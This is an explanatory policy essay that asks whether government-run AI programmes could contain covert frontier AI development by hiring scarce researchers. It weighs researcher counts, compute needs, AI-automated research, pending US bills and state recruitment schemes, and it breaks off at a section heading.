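# Can state-run AI programmes contain unauthorised AI development?

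## What is the claim that a public AI programme could contain unauthorised development?

A state-run AI programme is artificial intelligence research that one or more governments fund and direct, in their own laboratories or through contractors. Governments may want such a programme for military, industrial or scientific reasons, and some writers on AI policy think it could also help contain unauthorised development. If states restrict who may build the most capable systems, somebody will be tempted to build them anyway and will need skilled staff. A public programme with enough money might hire those staff first.

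Unauthorised development, in this debate, is AI development that breaks a law, a licence condition or an international agreement, whether or not anyone hides it. A covert project is unauthorised development that its organisers, who may themselves be a state, try to keep secret. Containment means keeping expertise from reaching unauthorised projects. The claim that a public programme could achieve it needs five things to be true:

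1. Few people can advance frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.
2. A covert project cannot do without some of them.
3. The public programme would hire the people whom a covert project could otherwise recruit.
4. Those people would stay, and would keep what they know to themselves.
5. Whoever remained outside could not get far.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. Hiring a thousand engineers away from Google and OpenAI takes nobody from a covert project unless some of them would have joined one. And if a covert project needs forty people, it is no worse off when half the field enters public service, as long as forty willing people remain. Staying matters because much of the expertise is tacit knowledge, which people learn by working alongside others and can hardly write down, so the programme loses it when they leave.

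### Where the idea comes from

The closest early precursor to this claim is *Accelerating AI* (McGinnis, 2010), a short essay by a law professor at Northwestern University. McGinnis was responding to Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who wanted humanity to give up the technologies that lead to human-level AI. McGinnis thought no such ban could work, because states would not give up a military advantage. A treaty would face the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament, and compliance would be even harder to verify, because a bomb takes heavy infrastructure while AI research "can be done in a garage". Joy had also proposed that scientists swear a kind of Hippocratic oath. McGinnis expected many to refuse it, governments to overrule some of those who took it, and private money to tempt others.

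He wanted grants instead of a ban, on the model of the US National Institutes of Health. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would pick projects that both advanced AI and came with safeguards. He doubted that prizes would work, since the government could not define the finishing line. He thought the programme should start "quite modest and inexpensive" and grow if it worked.

McGinnis expects the grants to help safe AI win a race. They would give researchers incentives to take safety seriously, and if safe AI kept a head start in computing power, it could help guard against other kinds. He never says that grants would draw people away from dangerous or hidden work. A reader might infer this from his talk of incentives, but it fits poorly with his own premises. A modest grant programme cannot fund everyone in the field. If a garage is enough to develop dangerous AI, the few people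 outside the programme could still do the harm, so the premise that undermines a ban also counts against containment.

Five years later, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, surveyed existing proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks. They give McGinnis's proposal two sentences, in a discussion of regulating research that also covers review boards with the power to forbid projects and international mass surveillance. They note that grants and review boards could both help safety research outpace capabilities research. They are less sure than McGinnis that research could be kept secret, because cutting-edge work tends to need large investments that even fairly ordinary surveillance might detect. They are "generally supportive of regulation" but do not know which form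 would work best, and they warn that rules may fail if developers privately regard them as a nuisance.

In discussing regulation, Sotala and Yampolskiy also do not claim that public hiring would draw researchers away from unauthorised projects. A footnote elsewhere in their survey mentions a suggestion that a lack of capable researchers constrains companies more than the pace of physical experiments does. The claim depends on such a scarcity, but they do not connect the scarcity with public hiring.

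*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) covers how to police AI research in much more detail. Scher wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which favours halting the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. He also thinks the relevant population is small, plausibly thousands or tens of thousands of people. He lists 28 mechanisms for enforcing a halt on research, including whistleblower rewards and sting operations, but not a programme to hire the researchers. The containment claim is therefore best read as an argument assembled from parts, several of which come from people arguing for other conclusions.

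### Where people enter

AI progress has three main inputs. Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run models, supplied mostly by specialised chips. Algorithms are the methods by which models learn and operate. Data is what models learn from. Scher argues that a lasting halt would have to cover all three, because algorithms and data would keep improving even if compute were capped.

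People matter most for algorithms, which improve largely through research. They also matter for data, because someone has to decide what to collect, filter or generate, and for compute, because getting thousands of chips to work together on one training run takes specialised skill.

Scher reports a 2025 analysis by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations used in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, or around 10²¹ operations in total. That is more than an ordinary consumer owns, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably detect it. McGinnis's garage example therefore still largely holds for the early stages of research.

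It holds up less well afterwards. Practitioners report that many ideas that work well in small experiments work less well in large ones, and Scher cites work by Gundlach and colleagues which found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations changes with the scale of training. A covert team that wanted to advance the frontier would have to test at scale, which would make it easier to detect.

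Such a team could also build on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Scher estimates that the knowledge available from the open-source community is perhaps several months behind the frontier. This gives reason to doubt the assumption that those left outside could not get far.

The need for human experts may also be temporary. Scher says most AI research currently requires both experts and compute. Once models can do the research themselves, it will require only compute, and copies of a model are much harder to find than people. Employing every expert would then do very little to help a government contain development by someone else who had the model and the chips.

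### Containment and deterrence

Containment limits the opportunity to do unauthorised work, as when an engineer's full-time job in a public programme keeps her skills away from other projects. This differs from deterrence, which makes her unwilling to join those projects, for example because she could go to prison. Scher relies on deterrence. He expects criminal penalties and social stigma to discourage people from doing banned research, and investors to withdraw as well.

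One programme can do both. Its staff might report attempts to recruit them, and its lead over rivals might make a small secret effort look pointless. This makes the evidence hard to interpret. If a state bans a line of research, opens a laboratory in the same year and then sees little covert work, nobody can tell from that alone whether the laboratory's jobs or the ban's penalties were responsible.

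### Who might break the rules

Scher has three sorts of violator in mind:

- Secret state projects, highly competent at security, perhaps with hidden data centres, whose existence inspectors may not even suspect. His example is a secret Manhattan Project for superintelligence.
- Established organisations that everyone knows about, such as OpenAI, DeepSeek or Prime Intellect, which are very good at AI and generally obey the law.
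- Rogue academics and other researchers with few resources, possibly moved by ideology, who would progress slowly or through some new paradigm, if at all.

Hiring would affect states, companies and ideologues very unequally. A state can call on its own citizens, whom a foreign programme's job offers may never reach. It could even use a public laboratory to train staff for a hidden one. The staff of a known company are easier to recruit, but inspectors already know where to find the company, and most of its staff would probably have stayed within the law anyway. A salary is a weak inducement for ideologues, who think the work is a duty.

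The claim looks strongest in a case that overlaps these groups, where a state or private organiser has money and chips but few experts and has to recruit from other people's laboratories. A rival offer to those experts could make a real difference.

### What kind of programme

"A public AI programme" can mean at least three different things, and the case for containment changes with each.

A national project that races to build advanced AI would find it easier to recruit the country's most capable people because it would offer them the work they most want to do. But it would keep producing the know-how it had to contain, and anyone who left would take the newest methods with them. It might also push other states to start their own projects.

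A joint international laboratory, modelled on the particle-physics centre CERN, could recruit from rival countries, including those most likely to develop AI in secret. But its staff would learn from one another, and many would eventually take that knowledge home.

The remaining possibility is that, during a halt, the government pays people with dangerous expertise to do other work, as Western governments did with Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. They could do useful work on tools for checking compliance. Scher lists several that still need a lot of research, especially tools for verifying how chips are being used. It is much less clear that someone who wanted to build the most capable model in the world would accept this work instead.

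McGinnis's grants are none of these. They would leave researchers where they already worked, free to advise whomever they liked.

### What would be unauthorised in December 2026

Building an AI model requires very little legal authorisation. No federal statute in the United States requires a developer to get a licence before training one. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, but not to get a permit before training. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and exempt research that stays in-house.

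American practice on *releasing* models has gone further than the statutes. An executive order of 2 June 2026 stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. But ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access, and later that month OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these steps together as de facto licensing. That seems a fair description of how releases are treated, but it does not apply to a laboratory that trains a model and keeps it in-house.

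The companies' own promises don't fill the gap either. Six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, but the pledges are voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company that ignored them would not be breaking the law.

Several bills would change this. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could deploy such a system without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The bill does not forbid training, but it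 counts anyone who takes steps to begin a training run as a developer, so on a plain reading someone who trained such a model in secret would breach the duty to take part even before deploying it. The bill would not cover small-scale research, because its threshold is about 100,000 times the compute behind half of the innovations that Barnett examined. The Energy Secretary would also have to recommend licensing requirements and develop options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization".

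The latest action on the bill was its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, according to Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a member of that committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that her support might be enough for the committee to consider the bill, if industry opposition didn't prevent it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

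Attention has shifted to newer bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious ones in early December, not including the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act would regulate development more closely. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models even before internal use, and regulators could limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

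The proposal closest to a licence for development is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would outlaw superintelligence and pause other advanced development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes the result as a permit system, with prison terms of up to 20 years and ten-year bans on individual employees working in the industry. Such bans could work against containment, since they would put experts out of lawful work without giving them anything else to do. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass in September's Republican-controlled Congress; Democrats take control in January.

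Internationally, rules defining unauthorised AI development exist only in draft. In 2025, Scher and colleagues published a model agreement that would combine controls on chips with restrictions on research. Scher uses the term "restricted research" for work that such an agreement would prohibit because it advances AI capabilities or weakens verification, but he leaves open where the boundary should be. If states adopted rules of this kind, an experiment on eight chips could be unauthorised development, and the authorities would care much more than they do now about the people able to run one.

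## How many skilled people does a covert AI project need?

Three Chinese developers have each built a near-frontier model with fewer than 200 credited contributors. The leading AI companies together employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff. A government that wanted to leave a covert project short of people would therefore have to hire almost all of them, unless only a much smaller group of them is essential. AI systems that do part of the research are also reducing the number of people needed.

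### Counting the researchers

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, made rough counts of the people relevant to frontier AI, because their draft treaty would have governments keep in touch with them. To estimate the technical staff of the top companies, they added up the people whom six developers had credited on a recent model:

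| Model | Developer | People credited |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Google | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 559 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 199 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 168 |

The lists contain 2,708 names in total. Anthropic and xAI publish too little for their staff to be counted, and other companies may also have capable staff, so Scher and colleagues put the total at around 5,000, almost half of which is an allowance for uncounted people.

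The figure is probably out of date too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that total staff at frontier companies grew by a factor of two to three each year between 2023 and 2025. Another year at that rate would raise the figure from 5,000 to between 10,000 and 15,000. But total staff includes salespeople and lawyers, and research teams may have grown more slowly.

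Scher and colleagues also report a common belief that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. Their only evidence is a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said he could think of fewer than 150 people to whom he would give a huge computing budget for building a frontier model. An executive has reason to be picky about who gets such a budget, and a state with no better candidates might settle for someone with a weaker record.

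Their wider circles are much larger. They estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, but they don't explain the figure, and attendees include students and people who have never trained a large model. The main chip companies employ about 900,000 people, of whom perhaps a few thousand are crucial researchers. Millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, judging by the 8 million users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face and the 4.8 million people who have taken Andrew Ng's machine-learning course.

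Few people can advance the frontier compared with the number who can write software, but containment depends on how many there are compared with the number a covert project needs. To leave fewer than the 199 people credited on DeepSeek-V3, a public programme would have to employ just over 96% of a pool of 5,000. If it employed 90%, the remaining 500 could staff two such teams. Many of them might refuse to break the law, but the programme's hiring would not be the reason. Containment looks more feasible if Luan's group is the relevant pool, since a rich government could plausibly afford to employ 150 people.

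The growth in AI companies' staff is also a reason to doubt that a covert project needs many experienced people. When a company's headcount doubles in a year, at least half of its staff at the end of that year are new. AI companies have still kept producing better models as they grew, so newcomers who work with experienced colleagues must become useful fairly quickly. A covert project might manage with a couple of dozen veterans and train the rest.

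### What experts know that papers leave out

A team can take a lot from published research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 17 innovations used in DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek developed five of them, though that count may be too high because developers tend to cite their own work. The rest came from other organisations, whose papers anyone can read.

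Papers mostly describe what worked, though. Barnett notes that they leave out the computing spent on failed experiments and early explorations, which may be large. Somebody who has spent three years in a leading laboratory remembers many of those failures and can save a new team from repeating them. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), an economics paper about skilled work in general, argues that people usually need some tacit knowledge to interpret and adapt written instructions. Its examples come from fields like investment banking, so it can't show how much tacit knowledge people need to train AI models.

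The best measurement for AI is indirect. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated how much of the variation in scores came from training compute, from progress shared across the field, and from lasting differences between developers. Differences between developers explained between 14% and 34% of the variation, depending on which models they included. At the frontier, however, compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance.

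Besides staff knowledge, this "secret sauce" includes good datasets and the use of one model to teach another, which a covert team might copy or steal. Experienced staff also do not guarantee an efficient model. Mertens and colleagues found that, even after adjusting for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than models at the 10th.

Their result still implies that a covert project would have more use for skilled people than its size suggests. Know-how matters least to a developer with an enormous number of chips and most to one trying to get good results from a small number, and a covert project has to keep its data centre small enough to hide.

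AI tools are now replacing some of that know-how. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes teams that held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during the year as coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) got better at troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding sessions. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and found that they were increasingly able to succeed at tasks outside their normal expertise. A project with such tools could do without some specialists, though both accounts come from companies with many experts who can tell when an agent's advice is bad.

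### Chips and people

Barnett found that about half of recent algorithmic innovations took less hardware than eight H100s, which seems to favour a small covert team. He catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the initial and usually most expensive stage of training a language model. All of them were used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the earlier models those two built on. For each innovation, he read the original paper, added up the operations used to train the models in it, and worked out the capacity of the hardware used.

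Eight H100s cost roughly $250,000 in 2025. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, used one machine with eight older, less powerful chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, developing ZeRO, a method of spreading training across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

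Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Researchers under such limits could also have used less compute. But he counted only the first paper on each idea, so his totals omit most of the later work of checking that the idea works in a big model. Hardware capacity per innovation has also roughly doubled each year, and on that trend the median would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028.

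*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think the later work matters more. Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. Most of the improvements each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

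Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers at a range of sizes, along with LSTMs, which were the leading design for language models before 2017. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they attribute 88% of the gains they could account for (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes whose benefit depends on scale: the switch to Transformers and Chinchilla scaling, a corrected rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest model had about 29 million parameters and frontier models have many billions.

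These two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Transformer is the most important scale-dependent innovation on Gundlach and colleagues' list, and its inventors developed it on a single machine with eight chips. A small covert team could make a similar discovery, but with eight chips it could not get most of the benefit, and it might not learn which of its other ideas would fail at larger scale. For example, the rule that Chinchilla scaling replaced was wrong partly because it was based on models that were too small.

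A rough calculation suggests that a team of DeepSeek's size might be able to repeat DeepSeek's work without anyone finding its chips. DeepSeek-V3's training run took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which 1,000 H100s could repeat in about five weeks on assumptions that Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. Experiments usually take far more compute than the final run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with similar ratios at Chinese companies. At that ratio, the experiments and final run together would take the 1,000 chips about a year. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but they say it is unclear whether one with 1,000 would be easy to find.

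Whether that team could replace missing experts with extra chips is harder to say. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek had divided their resources between staff and research compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper over this period while wages rose. If a company can easily use one in place of the other, it should respond by buying far more compute per employee. Their basic equation is

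ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

where K is research compute, H is headcount, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The number to estimate is σ, the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, compute and people can largely stand in for each other. Below 1 they are complements, so that more of either is of limited use without more of the other.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, σ, at 2.58, which makes them good substitutes. But they also tried a version in which research depends on the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. As the models grow, the same compute allows fewer such experiments. In this version σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments. Neither estimate is firm enough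 to plan around, because both rest on 27 observations and a guess that research compute was always a third of training compute.

Hiring would do more to contain unauthorised AI development if the second version is right. A state with a hidden data centre but hardly any experts would then be stuck. Under the first version, it could make up for this by buying more chips, though somebody would be more likely to notice them.

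### When AI does the research

All of this assumes that people do the research. Scher argues that once AI can do it, a covert project will need only compute and the trained parameters (or weights) of a good enough model. The project could run copies of the model on some of its chips to come up with ideas and write code, and use the rest for experiments. The organisers would no longer have to recruit people whose disappearance from their old jobs might attract attention.

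For this reason Scher considers secret data centres the hardest challenge. He proposes that governments stop anyone from developing models capable of AI research, for example by limiting how much computer code goes into their training data. As a fallback, governments would keep any such models from spreading. He doubts that companies' security could stop a well-resourced state from stealing one.

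How much AI research AI already does depends on what one counts:

- **Code.** By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much per day as in 2024.
- **Working time.** In mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June the agents' total had still been below the humans'.
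- **Whole tasks.** OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours without human help, as Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported in November. They fail at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, meaning the running of trained models.

None of these measures the share of progress due to AI, which is one of the figures Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to publish. The nearest substitute is an estimate of how much more each researcher gets done with AI. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, calculated from Anthropic's code figures that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output there, provided the new code is as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. The median answer in a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff was a fourfold increase, which Anthropic considers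 somewhat too high.

If output per person has doubled, 84 people could do the work of the 168 credited on Kimi K2, and if it has quadrupled, 42 could. These estimates are rough, because the tools speed up some parts of the job much more than others, and a covert team might not have access to the best ones. How much the tools help also depends on the team's goal. A team trying to overtake the frontier would have to beat companies with the same tools or better. Under an international halt, the frontier would stop advancing, and a team that only had to reach a fixed level of capability would get the full benefit of the tools.

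A covert project can start from an open-weight model and skip the most expensive part of training. It can also use one as a coding agent without any company seeing its requests. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations each. They have openly released many of these, and Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot feasibly stop people from using them. Their draft treaty would restrict only large modifications.

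Agents can already make some modifications to models by themselves. *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026) describes FrontierML, a benchmark that gives an agent $10, $50 or $200 to produce a working model for one of 21 tasks. The agent chooses the design and buys the data and compute itself. Stronger agents reliably did better with larger budgets. In 28% of attempts, the agents trained new parts for an existing model or trained a model from scratch. These projects are very small compared with building a frontier model, but a few years ago each would have needed a machine-learning engineer.

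Open models are not far behind the frontier. Scher estimates that the open-source community's knowledge lags by perhaps several months. In 2025, Scher and colleagues similarly estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have all released the weights of strong models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that greater secrecy at the frontier could considerably slow developers with small budgets, but that they would still catch up in the long run as long as the field shares some of its advances. A public programme that hired the leading researchers and stopped them publishing might therefore gain time, but it could do nothing about models that people have already downloaded.

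### Whether judgement and experiments remain bottlenecks

Others dispute Scher's prediction that compute will be enough, arguing that research also takes good judgement about what to try and that AI has not shown much of it yet. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a direct test by the research institute Epoch AI. Agents had to discover a new training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite experiments costing thousands of dollars. The result is early and covers a single innovation, but the test covers research judgement, which figures on code leave out. People at OpenAI also still set the research priorities, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents there produce. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour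 tasks that those agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

Some evidence from Anthropic points the other way. The company had a group of agents work on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, for about $18,000 in compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. In another test, Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done next. Its best model's suggestion beat the human's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. Because the test used only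 moments when the human was doing badly, the 64% overstates how well the model compares with researchers in general.

Anthropic also argues that judgement matters less than people think, because ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, a covert project with mediocre judgement and plenty of compute would still make progress, though more slowly than the best laboratories.

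Cunningham and colleagues address a related question, whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. In their model, it could if the product of three numbers is greater than 1. The first is how much algorithmic progress a given growth in research effort brings, which they put at about 1 because both have been roughly tripling each year. The second is how much a one-point gain in a model's capabilities increases research productivity. The third is how strongly better algorithms raise those capabilities, about 6.5 on the scale they use. The second number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is 9%, and rising. On these estimates, accelerating AI progress still required growing outside inputs in September 2026, including human researchers. They stress that the numbers are very uncertain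 and do not rule out that the threshold will be crossed soon.

Other models start by assuming whether AI research will still need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that some research tasks are always left to humans, so AI never automates all of the work, while Eth and Davidson (2025) assume full automation and examine what would follow. A government therefore can't use either paper to predict whether a covert project will still need skilled people in 2028, the year by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision.

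If large experiments limit progress, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version, a covert project with thousands of AI systems doing research would still have to wait for its chips to run the experiments, and governments would do better to look for the chips than to hire people. If judgement is the limit, a covert project needs a few people with a good sense of what to try, perhaps from the group of under 150 that Luan had in mind. A public programme could try to employ all such people, but it would have to know who they were, and it might fail if it missed even three or four.

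## How do states recruit AI researchers, and can they match private employers?

Governments can hire capable AI researchers, but the researchers whom leading companies most want to keep usually have much better offers from private employers. Matching private pay for 1,000 researchers would cost perhaps $3.7 billion a year. The United States could afford that, but its ordinary rules on public salaries would not allow it. So far it has used public money mainly to test companies' models and to apply AI to other sciences.

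### What the public bodies do

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). By July 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects (Stan 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*), an average of about $18 million each.

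Hardly any of the October awards went to the kind of work a covert AI project would need. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) lists twelve projects that share $159 million. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will simulate its fusion device, the University of California San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures, and Fermilab will design microchips that survive radiation and extreme cold. In these projects, scientists are applying AI to their own fields, although the department calls the technology "Super Intelligence".

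Darío Gil, who runs the mission, also counts frontier models tailored to science among its most important goals, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). But a model for protein folding is narrower than the general-purpose systems that OpenAI or Anthropic build, and an engineer who has spent years on those systems would find little of her usual work in the mission.

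The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the US Commerce Department, tests companies' models for dangerous capabilities and works with developers on how to measure them. Congress allowed up to $10 million to set it up in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. Britain's AI Security Institute had much more to spend, about £66 million a year in 2025, and had over 100 technical staff. It tests models before and after release and does its own safety research. Neither institute trains frontier models, so anyone who joins from a leading laboratory must stop building them.

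Who these bodies attract matters as much for containment as what they pay. They attract people who already worry about AI risks or want to use AI in physics and biology, few of whom would have joined a covert project anyway.

### Pay scales and ways around them

An ordinary US federal salary cannot exceed $197,200 in 2026. Agencies can ask for permission to pay more for critical posts, but still far less than AI companies pay. Britain's AI Security Institute adds a technical allowance to its civil-service salaries, and in 2025 most of its offers fell between £65,000 and £145,000.

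A government could pay AI researchers more than its own pay scale allows by having contractors employ them. Gil oversees 17 national laboratories with over 40,000 scientists, according to the podcast newsletter scsp222. Contractors run all but one of these laboratories, and the contractors' staff are not federal employees, so the federal pay scale does not apply to them. However, Congress limits how much of a contractor's salaries the government will reimburse.

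China relies more on lump sums. Its Thousand Talents Program, which began in 2008, offered a living allowance of 1 million yuan (about $144,000) and at least 10 million yuan to set up a laboratory. By 2018 it had brought back more than 8,000 people from all fields, according to *Academic Career Development of Chinese Returnees With Overseas Ph.D. Degrees*. The newer Qiming Plan offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), as well as research grants and help with housing.

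The Thousand Talents Program often let recruits keep their American posts while they also worked in China. This arrangement suits a state that wants to learn from recruits, but it does not help contain unauthorised AI development because the recruits stay in their existing jobs.

### Contracts with private laboratories

A government can also contract with AI companies instead of hiring their researchers. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. This is by far the quickest way to get frontier expertise, because the companies have already recruited the teams, paid for the chips and trained the models.

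Companies will accept a Pentagon contract for far less than it would cost to replace them. But the researchers still answer to their employer, and next year they may work for someone else. The contract could forbid the researchers from helping anyone outside the project, and the Pentagon could require clearances. Without such terms, other employers can still hire the researchers, even though the Pentagon is paying for their current work.

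### Compute, fellowships and secondments

Some researchers would accept a lower salary for things they can't get elsewhere, and a state can offer chips, secret data and unusual problems. FedScoop reported that the US Department of Energy's Genesis platform will run on a variety of models, including open-weight models and classified ones that the department will treat like sensitive data. Britain's AI Security Institute can test some models before their public release.

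Compute is a strong inducement for a university researcher, who may have to queue for a few dozen chips, but a weak one for someone at Google. It also costs far more than salaries. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) says that Gil has spent months asking Congress for more money and has had to deny reports that his office was taking it from other research to pay for the mission.

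Fellowships reach people earlier and more cheaply. In October 2026 the Energy Department announced fellowships for about 100 doctoral students who will study both AI and another science (*Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership*, 2026). It plans to spend up to $100 million over four years, or $250,000 per student a year, but only $20 million of that falls in fiscal 2027 and the rest depends on Congress. Each fellow will do one placement at a national laboratory and another with a company.

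The company placement makes sense if the goal is to train a national workforce, but it undermines containment, because the programme produces new experts and introduces them to private employers. The US Tech Force, which the government announced in December 2025, does this too. It set out to recruit about 1,000 technologists at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year, with partner companies lending managers. Recruits would serve for only two years, after which the partner companies would consider them for jobs.

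The fellowship is also limited to domestic students, which rules out many of the people who do AI research in America. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports on a sample of authors from NeurIPS 2019, a leading machine-learning conference. Of those at US institutions, only 31% had taken their first degree in the United States, and 27% had taken it in China. A secret national project that accepted only citizens would leave a large part of the field to other employers.

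### Visas and relocation money

American cuts to science in 2025 prompted several foreign recruitment schemes, according to TribLive. Canada announced a 12-year programme worth $1.2 billion, or $100 million a year. The European Union put €500 million into "Choose Europe for Science". The Austrian Academy of Sciences offered 25 American scientists fellowships of €500,000 over four years. These schemes cover science in general, so only a small part of the money can go to AI.

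Universities report arrivals in single or low double figures. Aix-Marseille University, which started early, had hired six people from the United States. Paris-Saclay said it could afford ten or twelve experienced recruits at most. The robotics engineer Wali Malik left a company in Massachusetts to set up a lab at an institute for biomedical AI in Vienna, and helped recruit four more researchers from American universities. He said that research salaries in Vienna were a third lower than American ones and that Europe was far behind in compute. He thought it was possible to recruit people there but questioned whether they would stay.

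China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers foreigners large grants, while the Trump administration has made it harder for American companies to hire abroad. ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) excerpts an interview with Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. He argued that elite researchers, founders and executives still have the contacts and money to cross borders despite such obstacles, but that students and mid-career engineers may move less. A covert project could hire most of its team from among these students and engineers, so tighter visas might slightly limit its foreign recruitment while also keeping the same people out of public programmes abroad.

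### Duty and compulsion

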